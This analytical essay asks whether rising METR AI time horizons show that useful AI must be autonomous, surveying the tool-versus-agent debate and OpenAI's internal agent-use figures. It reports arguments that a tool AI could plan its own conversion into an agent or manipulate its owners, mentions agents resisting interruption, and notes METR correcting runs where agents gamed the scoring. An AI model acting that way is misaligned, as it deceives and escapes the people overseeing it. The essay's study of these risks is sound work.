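# Whether growth in AI task horizons shows that usefulness and autonomy go together

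## The claim that useful AI must be autonomous AI

Tool AI is software that computes something and displays the answer, leaving a person to decide what to do with it. A route planner is the standard example. An AI agent uses software tools in a loop to pursue a task, and chooses its own next steps. Writers on AI safety have argued since the late 2000s about whether tool AI is a viable alternative to agents once AI becomes very capable. If tools can supply most of what people want, society can get much of the benefit while leaving action to people. But if an AI has to plan and act on its own to be of much use, anyone who wants the benefit must face the problem of controlling agents.

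Recent measurements have revived the argument. Since March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has published AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR's running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, shows that these horizons are growing exponentially. Some readers take this as confirmation that AIs are ceasing to be tools. For example, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites METR and argues that "the longer the task, the more initiative the AI will need". The original texts make several different arguments, so whether the growth confirms the old argument depends on which one is meant.

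### The exchange of 2012

Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend the Institute. The Institute was a small research charity whose staff expected a vastly superhuman AI to maximise a utility function, which scores outcomes, and wanted to work out beforehand how to make that function harmless. Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute simply assumed the AI would be an agent.

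Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and traffic, and shows the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the advice. Tricking the driver serves no purpose in the program. He described tools and agents as two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences of A and the alternatives to it, while an agent executes A. Programmers can choose the summary over the execution wherever they can separate the calculation from the step that follows, which he thought was possible in nearly all existing software. He wrote that a general AI in tool mode "could be extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than one in agent mode.

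Karnofsky had already heard three replies to his argument. The first was that powerful AI will come from self-improvement and so must be an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and remain a tool. The second was that a tool must act in order to gather data. He answered that it can take its existing data D as given and recommend gathering more, and that people could later let it skip review steps that experience had shown to be unnecessary for safety. The third was that people would build agents anyway, to outrun their rivals. Karnofsky did not really dispute this, and thought it called for security measures against reckless builders. But people choosing to build agents does not show that tools are less useful.

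Yudkowsky (2008), the Institute's best-known researcher, had already considered a version of the proposal, a superintelligence that only answers questions, in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He objected that it still "needs goals in order to decide how to think". It must choose what information to acquire, how to pick an answer out of an enormous space, and how to improve its own code. Karnofsky quoted the passage and found it vague, since existing software already runs powerful searches in tool mode.

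Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky within a few months. He allowed that a planning machine without the power to act might be the right thing to build, but denied that it would be simple or obviously safe. On a hard problem no planner can examine every action, so its answer depends on the shortcuts in its search as well as on the goal. The planner must also explain its answer to people. If it recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, no human can independently confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. Scoring the machine on how well people's beliefs match the outcome gives it an incentive to shape both the beliefs and the outcome. A safe tool and a safe agent would also share most of their components, such as a model of the world and a model of the user, so building either would take much the same expertise.

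Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally waits for approval. A computer reallocates its memory without approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice only the programs that prompt them for input. Designers weigh the drawbacks of human advice against its benefits and, in his view, usually leave it out. This is the closest his reply comes to claiming that useful AI will be autonomous AI, and it is an observation about design trade-offs. The 2008 passage is more absolute, but it concerns how a machine thinks and has little to do with whether anyone permits it to act.

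Karnofsky later came to agree partly with his critics. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He also wrote that the transparency he had counted on was hard to achieve with modern methods. He still saw some potential in the tool approach, but thought there was a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

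### Two ways for an agent to win

The fullest case against tool AIs comes from the independent writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The economic half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that as one step of a process gets faster, the remaining steps come to take up most of the time. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, even infinitely fast software can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. A human overseer who causes half the delay in a trading system therefore limits it to twice its present speed, which is crippling in trading.

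People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and this still won games. By Gwern's account, human mistakes began to decide games around 2007, some as trivial as a misclick. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters will slow the shift to agents, but expects the pressure to persist because people who use a route planner, for example, want to reach their destination without driving there.

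By the same formula, if a job takes five hours and a person needs five minutes to check the result, AI can make the work at most sixty times faster. The possible gain therefore depends heavily on how long a person needs to check an AI's output before relying on it. An agent may well be worth more than a route planner, but drivers still find route planners very useful.

Gwern thinks the other half of the case matters more, which is that agents will also be more intelligent because they choose their own data, computation and experiments. For example, a learner that has to find the point between 0 and 1 where a label switches from "no" to "yes" needs on the order of 1/ε random examples to locate it to within ε. If it picks each example itself, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs only about log(1/ε). For a precision of one thousandth, that is roughly ten examples instead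 of a thousand. Gwern finds similar gains throughout machine-learning research of the later 2010s, in networks that choose which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, or which training examples to use next. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing itself. Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool, so given enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, it can match any tool and sometimes beat it.

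Gwern uses "action" very broadly here. In his sense, a translation program acts when it concentrates on one part of a sentence, even though it only displays text to the user. Karnofsky's tool could take any number of such actions while calculating A. AlphaGo could learn by self-play and then show a human player the move it selected. Gwern makes a good case that letting systems make choices during training and computation makes them more capable, but it does not follow that users must let the finished system act without approval.

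Large language models then gave both men some evidence for their views. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) observed that nearly all the computation behind such a model goes into predicting how a sequence continues, and called the result a generic problem-solver that is not an agent. In a discussion the same year, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because companies were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

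Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that if a tool AI is asked for the best plan to reach a goal using its owner's resources, the AI itself is one of those resources, and possibly the most capable. For many goals, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this indirectly, by arranging matters so that people always follow the tool's advice. A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop will stop. The reply in the thread was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. That seems right, but the argument applies only where the search covers plans that involve the AI, whereas Google Maps, for example, searches over roads. Even a tool with a wider search can only recommend being turned into an agent, and the owner still has to agree.

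### Three claims that need different evidence

These texts contain three separate claims. The *necessity claim* is that an AI cannot be very useful unless it plans and acts on its own. Because this claim is universal, one large, well-measured exception would refute it. Big gains from assistance, meaning AI help with a short piece of work whose result a person checks before going on, would therefore count heavily against it. The claim would gain support if models kept improving while the gains from assistance stayed small, and value appeared only where people let the system work on its own. Defenders could dispute whether a given gain is large enough to count, since "very useful" has no agreed threshold. They can also reply that the 2012 debate was about machines far beyond human ability. Results from today's offices do not refute a version of the claim limited to problems like Yudkowsky's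 protein, where people cannot reliably check the result.

The weaker *added-value claim* is that an AI which acts on its own is worth more than an equally able one which only advises. A fair test gives the same model the same work under both arrangements, then compares the value of the results after subtracting the cost of errors and checking. RAND, a US research organisation, has modelled such a comparison. Comparing a 2026 agent with a 2023 chatbot would mostly measure three years of progress. Gwern's chess history shows that the answer can change with time. Advanced chess was evidence against the claim while human choices among the program's moves still won games, but became evidence for it once the humans were the main source of errors.

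The *danger claim* is that the autonomy that makes AI useful also brings the goal pursuit that makes it dangerous. *Aren't AIs just tools?* contains a version of this claim, that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, and Soares has argued that finishing long tasks requires something like wanting an outcome. Testing the claim requires data on whether systems trained on long tasks work around instructions, resist interruption or keep pursuing a goal the user has withdrawn more often than equally able systems trained otherwise. Sales and task lengths cannot settle this. Agents that finish long jobs and reliably stop when told to would count against the claim.

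If the necessity and danger claims both hold, no design is both safe and very useful, and a rule confining AI to the role of a tool would lose the benefit. If only the added-value and danger claims hold, such a design exists, but people who choose it give up some usefulness that their less careful competitors keep. One can then try to measure how much they give up.

### Three things people call autonomy

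The word "autonomous" also covers several quantities. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work an AI can handle. METR states explicitly that it is not how long an AI can act alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* criticizes the time horizon even as a measure of difficulty, arguing that the time a task takes does not, in general, describe how hard it is. Run time is how long an agent works between human inputs. Latitude is how much an agent may do without human approval, and users and designers set it.

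*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a decision separate from the agent's capability. The essay describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. Its running example is a single agent, with one model and one set of tools, that helps produce a research report.

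| User's role | What the user still does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs all the work | The agent offers search terms, summaries and code completions |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | The user edits the agent's plan and keeps the data analysis |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and direction | The agent revises its plan after comments and asks which literature to explore |
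| Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off on consequential steps | The user supplies a password and confirms the report's format |
| Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | The agent delivers a finished report |

The model and tools are the same in every row, so a very capable agent can operate at any level. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent's tools can limit its agency. A program that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it may still run unsupervised all day. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) takes up this distinction and adds that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it.

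Autonomy is not completely separate from capability. Feng and colleagues propose assigning an agent's autonomy level by running it without help and then adding user involvement until it passes a set threshold. A weak agent will need more help, so the level partly measures ability. A sensible reading is that ability limits how much autonomy is worth granting, and that any amount below that limit is a free choice. In practice, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

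A task can be difficult even when the model runs briefly and has almost no latitude to act on its own. In a hypothetical case, a mathematician gives a model a problem that would take a specialist twenty hours. The model returns a proof in a single reply after fifteen minutes, and the mathematician checks it before using it.

In the other job, an agent checks once a minute, for a week, whether a website is up. The run time is 168 hours, but each check would take a person perhaps ten seconds. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by that rule the week of monitoring is a ten-second task done 10,080 times. The agent's latitude depends on the owner, who may let it restart the server or only raise an alarm. Neither choice changes the difficulty of the checks or the run time. Like the first job, this one could be worth a fortune or nothing.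 It does require reliability. An agent that gets one check in a thousand wrong will make about ten mistakes in the week. To have a 90% chance of making none, it needs an error rate near one in 100,000, assuming the errors are independent.

### Why a shared upward trend settles little

Time horizons and spending on AI have both risen, and growing general ability could explain both increases even if autonomy adds no value. Suppose that general ability *C* improves every year, that the horizon is *cC*, and that the value people get is *aC* + *bL*, where *L* is latitude. If *b* is zero, latitude adds nothing, but horizon and value still rise in proportion because ability drives both. Finding *b* requires cases in which *L* differs while *C* stays the same. The trends do not establish the other two claims either. The necessity claim depends on what the same models would have been worth as closely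 checked assistants, which the trends do not show, and neither series measures whether a system pursues goals against its user's wishes.

A further limitation of METR's series is that none of its tasks involves a multi-turn exchange with a person, as one of its main authors wrote in a note on the method's limits (METR, 2026). The agent gets its instructions and works alone until it finishes or fails. Its latitude therefore hardly varies across the graph, while the difficulty of the work it can complete under this arrangement changes. *Aren't AIs just tools?* is right that a longer task in this setting leaves more decisions to the AI. Outside the test, however, a manager could often break the same job into half-hour pieces and check each one.

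Task horizons and usefulness also do not always grow together. Epoch AI, a research group, asked why systems with horizons of about an hour had not automated more of the tasks that take people less than an hour, such as most emails. This may be partly because people underuse the systems, though Epoch AI put more weight on limits in what the systems can do. Better evidence on autonomy would come from comparing people who use the same model in the same month but give it different amounts of freedom, or from experiments that assign the amount of freedom at random.

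## METR's time horizons: how they are measured and how fast they grow

METR devised the time horizon because benchmark scores are hard to interpret. A rise from 40% to 60% on a test shows that a model has improved but gives little idea of what work it can now do. Once the best models score close to 100%, the test can no longer rank them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common scale based on how long tasks take people. The scale covers both GPT-2, a 2019 model that managed tasks of about two seconds, and models that can finish a day's programming.

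### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's first suite contains 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and thirty hours. One nine-minute task, for example, is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The remaining seven are eight-hour research problems in machine learning. A program scores every answer.

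To measure how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt it, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average would. For instance, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. The first study drew on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and the researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks themselves.

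METR then tests agents, each of which combines a model with software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. In the first study, each agent attempted every task about eight times, and METR now uses six runs. METR turns graded scores into passes and failures by setting the pass mark at human performance. Staff also look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct the scores.

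Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. The parameter α reflects the agent's ability, and β is the amount by which the log odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon *h* is the length at which the right-hand side equals zero, so log₂ *h* = α/β, and the right-hand side becomes β log₂(*h*/*t*).

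Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.6. A 2-hour task is two doublings shorter than 8 hours, so the log odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which gives odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a 77% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, or log odds of 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and halving 8 hours 2.31 times gives about 97 minutes. Despite its 8-hour horizon, the agent would fail about one in five tasks of that length.

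Real agents show a similar gap. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) recorded METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 at its release as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Both figures come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. METR has pointed out that solving a few more very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because it flattens the fitted curve. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

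The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and the model may always succeed on some and always fail on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks it reliably completes can therefore delegate them with far more confidence than the 50% figure suggests.

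### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates and found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In March 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a second suite of 228 tasks and revised the earlier estimates. The last row of the table comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher.

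| Model | First estimate | 50% horizon, first suite | 50% horizon, second suite (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 min | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | none | about 12 h (5 h 18 min to 66 h) |

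Changing the tasks also changed the trend. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration depends on which tasks METR used.

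By the spring of 2026 the best models were passing nearly every task in the second suite. METR can't accurately estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time unless the model fails enough tasks, and these models failed too few. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide, with an upper end more than twelve times its lower end. METR (2026) noted in an analysis of its modelling assumptions that none of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

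In the update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That doubling rate is roughly a tenfold increase per year. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours took five doublings in about 20 months, or one every four months. This agrees fairly well with the official rate, though it is only a rough check because the two horizons come from different tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information and describes the current level as about a working week, but at eight hours a day, 27 hours is closer to three and a half days.

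Extrapolating further is risky. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that AIs would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, AIs would get there in the autumn of 2027. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the second suite, found that four plausible growth curves fit the existing data about equally well and diverge strongly afterwards. Cotra's forecasts show how easily a single model's result can sway a forecaster. In January 2026 her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours, though measured on different tasks, is close to her original guess.

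### Tasks that need judgment

All of the horizons above come from tasks with checkable answers. For the November update, METR also tested models on work relevant to AI research whose quality only people can assess. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, but they did see progress. The best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

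The way companies train models probably partly explains this. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can reward good answers quickly, as it can in coding and mathematics. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress might not have accelerated similarly on work whose results are harder to check. METR has only a few judgment tasks, so it cannot yet say how fast models are improving on them.

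This matters for the argument about autonomy because work that is easy to check also takes the least human time to delegate. Suppose a manager gives an agent ten jobs that would each take a person 27 hours, the agent succeeds at five, and a person needs an hour to check each result. The five successes save 135 hours of work and the checking takes ten, so the manager saves 125 hours even if staff have to do the other five jobs. If each check took 15 hours, checking would take 150 hours, more than the agent saved. METR scores results automatically, which takes almost no human time, so its longest horizons come from the setting that favours delegation most.

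The scorers also grade a finished product in the judgment tasks. A researcher who would never adopt an AI's evaluation design unchanged might still use two good ideas from it. METR's scores do not measure that kind of help, so weak results on judgment tasks are stronger evidence against delegating the work to AI than against using AI to assist with it.

### What makes a task long

METR's scale applies to single, coherent pieces of work, so a thousand one-hour problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task. Finding a few facts in ten million words of text does not count as a long task either, because many people, or many copies of a model, could each search a part without needing to know what the others had found. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

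This is a sensible rule for measuring difficulty, but it leaves out much paid work. Sorting 100,000 customer complaints would take a company years of human labour, yet an AI with a two-minute horizon might do most of it. The value of such work can grow without any change in the horizon.

METR says the horizon measures neither how long an agent can work alone nor the share of jobs AI can automate. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer or a recent hire, whereas most employees know their employer's systems well. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on real repairs to METR's software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. By that ratio, a job that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer 27 to 96 minutes. An employer deciding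 whether to delegate a job would compare the agent with the maintainer, so the headline horizon overstates how much of an experienced employee's time the agent can save.

### How well the measure holds up

Most real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, including whether the problem is new, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. They had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information. But success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

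In follow-up work, METR also found that agents succeed much less often when someone judges their work as a whole instead of relying on a program's tests. Code that passes every test can still be unusable, for example because it is poorly documented. Differences between domains are even larger. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so no single "AI time horizon" can be right for work in general. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds much shorter horizons in OpenAI's and Google's records of real delegated work.

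*Against the METR graph*, an essay by Nathan Witkin in Transformer, argues against people who share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Defenders of the graph often reply that other benchmarks show the same pattern. In a comment at Transformer, Witkin answered that these benchmarks can't confirm METR's result because they share its weaknesses. He said that annotators guessed many of the task times, that the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and that the leading AI companies tune their models aggressively for all of these benchmarks.

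METR concedes much of this. In its guide to the measure, it describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour and denies that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs. To defend the trend, METR can point to its results on messier tasks and to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, faster than on METR's own tasks. But SWE-bench Verified is an industry standard, the kind of test Witkin says companies train for, and its task times are annotators' estimates. The messiness result is the better answer, but it comes from METR's own suite and still relies on automatic scoring, and neither result settles Witkin's objection about training.

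The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs, using a method that does not assume a straight-line relationship between human time and difficulty. They found that tasks get steadily harder for AIs the longer they take humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range before March 2025, so this finding casts more doubt on the growth before then than on the growth since. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

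METR treats the time humans need for each task as exactly known, even if only a few people attempted the task, several of them failed, or an expert guessed the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who fail would often have needed longer than those who succeed.

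The trend is more reliable than the levels because if every human time is too low by the same factor, every horizon is too low by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error distorts the trend only if it changes with task length. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. The human times on those tasks would then be too short relative to the times on easy tasks, and true growth would be faster than the graph shows. If estimates exaggerate the length of the longest tasks, true growth would be slower than the graph shows. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its second suite, and most of the human times in the November suite are estimates too. The evidence for rapid growth is good, but the evidence that the best models can do 27-hour tasks in particular is weaker.

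### What the growth shows about autonomy

The evidence is direct for the first meaning of autonomy, the difficulty of the work an AI can handle without help. Agents can now complete much harder software tasks than they could in early 2025, and some of the improvement is in skills that matter when an agent works unsupervised. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs by GPT-4 and by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of 31 runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. The number of runs abandoned too early rose from 8 to 16, though o1 was failing at harder tasks. An agent that notices its own mistakes needs less help from a person, but the same skill would also improve the answers of a model that only advises.

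Time horizons are only indirect evidence of how long agents run. The fitted curve does not include the time agents spend working, and a faster agent may finish a harder task sooner than its predecessor finished an easy one. If an agent worked four times as fast as a person, a 27-hour task would take it nearly seven hours. Longer horizons therefore make long runs possible, but they do not show how often people want them.

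An agent's owners decide how much freedom it gets, whatever its horizon, but its success rates give them a reason to limit that freedom. With the slope from the earlier illustration, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours and a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. METR has too few short tasks to confirm the 99% figure, but if it is even roughly right, a company that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred would still need someone to check most of the agent's work.

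## Research work handed to agents inside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use AI agents to help develop their next models, and figures on this work became public for each company in 2026. Unlike METR's test tasks, this is work that someone at the company wanted done, and researchers can step in when an agent goes wrong. The figures therefore give some idea of how useful agents are with and without human help.

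### What OpenAI counts as success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026, draws on tasks that the company's research staff gave to coding agents during their ordinary work. An "agentic classifier", itself an AI agent, judged how the tasks turned out. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time each would take a person, whereas METR has timed people on many of its tasks. OpenAI counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish and excluded any that the classifier was unsure about. It also left out of its graph any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

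These exclusions probably favour work with a clear result. Code that crashes is easy to classify, but it may take weeks to find out whether an agent's interpretation of an experiment was sound. The classifier might also pass work that a researcher would reject. OpenAI, which called its measurements preliminary, found that success rates generally rose between January and July but agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

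The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on 18 November. OpenAI had updated its method, and its main figures now gave the share of tasks that agents completed with no intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models.

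OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures do not isolate improvement in the agents. Suppose, for example, that every two-to-four-hour task was either monitoring or serving code, and that agents never got better at either. If monitoring went from none of these tasks to 39%, the overall success rate would still rise from 25% to 46%, nearly all of the reported increase. OpenAI had noted in September that agents were doing much more monitoring than in January, but it had also noted that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work. If the tasks within each band got harder, the figures understate the true improvement.

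### What the agents are worth to researchers

Researchers use these agents heavily despite the failures. The September figures in the table come from OpenAI and describe mid-August. The later figures come from EconoTimes and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
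| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so a ratio of 3.1 means that agents ran for about 25 hours for every eight-hour day a person worked. OpenAI adds together the hours of agents that run simultaneously, so six agents running for one hour add six hours to the total. More than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents. The ratio therefore does not show how long any one agent works before a person steps in. It also does not measure results, since an agent that runs all night without making progress adds as many hours as one that fixes a serious bug in that time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times as much science.

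The dollar figures are what an outside customer would pay for the same use, and they have been growing very fast. Emberson fitted the trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, published by Epoch AI. But OpenAI lists several possible causes for the growth, including a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the models behave, so spending can rise without any more work getting done. OpenAI also doesn't have to pay list prices for its own agents, though they use computing power that it could put to other uses. When it restricted experiments with its Astra models in August, other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed in the training work it analysed. The heavy use suggests that OpenAI considers the agents worth having, but it does not show how much more than their cost they are worth.

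OpenAI came closer to measuring value when it asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep access to frontier agents. The period in question was three months, according to The Rundown AI. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, a team that lost 40% of its people would break even only if the agents made the remaining members about 67% more productive (1/0.6 = 1.67). The implied gain is smaller if the team can lose its least productive members first.

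Answers like these are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised a similar staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions had been hard to get in earlier METR research. The question at OpenAI was also hypothetical, since nobody had to give up a colleague. Because it covers everything the agents do, the answers show little about autonomy in particular. A researcher who valued the agents mainly for experiments they run overnight could give the same answer as one who valued them mainly for quick explanations of error messages.

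### Why agents that often fail are still useful

Some of the two-to-four-hour tasks that agents did not finish alone in October, 54% of the total, succeeded after a person intervened. If people had to help with more than half of the successful tasks, as OpenAI found for the four-to-eight-hour band in its earlier data, the total success rate is more than double the unaided rate. In March, the total would have been over 26%, compared with 13% unaided. The same calculation would raise October's 35% to over 70%, but the share of successes that need help may have fallen by then, and the two reports use different methods.

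OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" relies on this kind of help. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If the definition did not include human direction, the claim would be hard to reconcile with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day.

Delegating a task can also save time even when the agent usually fails. If an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task, it saves the researcher an average of 1.38 hours, so delegating is worthwhile if briefing the agent and checking the result takes less than 83 minutes. For a six-hour task at 35%, the limit is 126 minutes. Handing over the longer task can therefore save more time, even though the agent fails more often, if the result doesn't take much longer to check. This calculation assumes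 that the researcher notices every failure. A subtle bug that gets into a large training run could waste far more time than the agent ever saved.

Some of the benefit comes from much smaller jobs. OpenAI staff say agents are particularly good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also declined. In many of these cases, a researcher presumably gets stuck, asks an agent, tries the suggestion and carries on, which is closer to assistance than to autonomous work. A model could be very useful for this without being able to finish a four-hour task alone. This counts against the claim that autonomy is necessary for usefulness, though OpenAI has not estimated how much of the agents' total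 value comes from such help.

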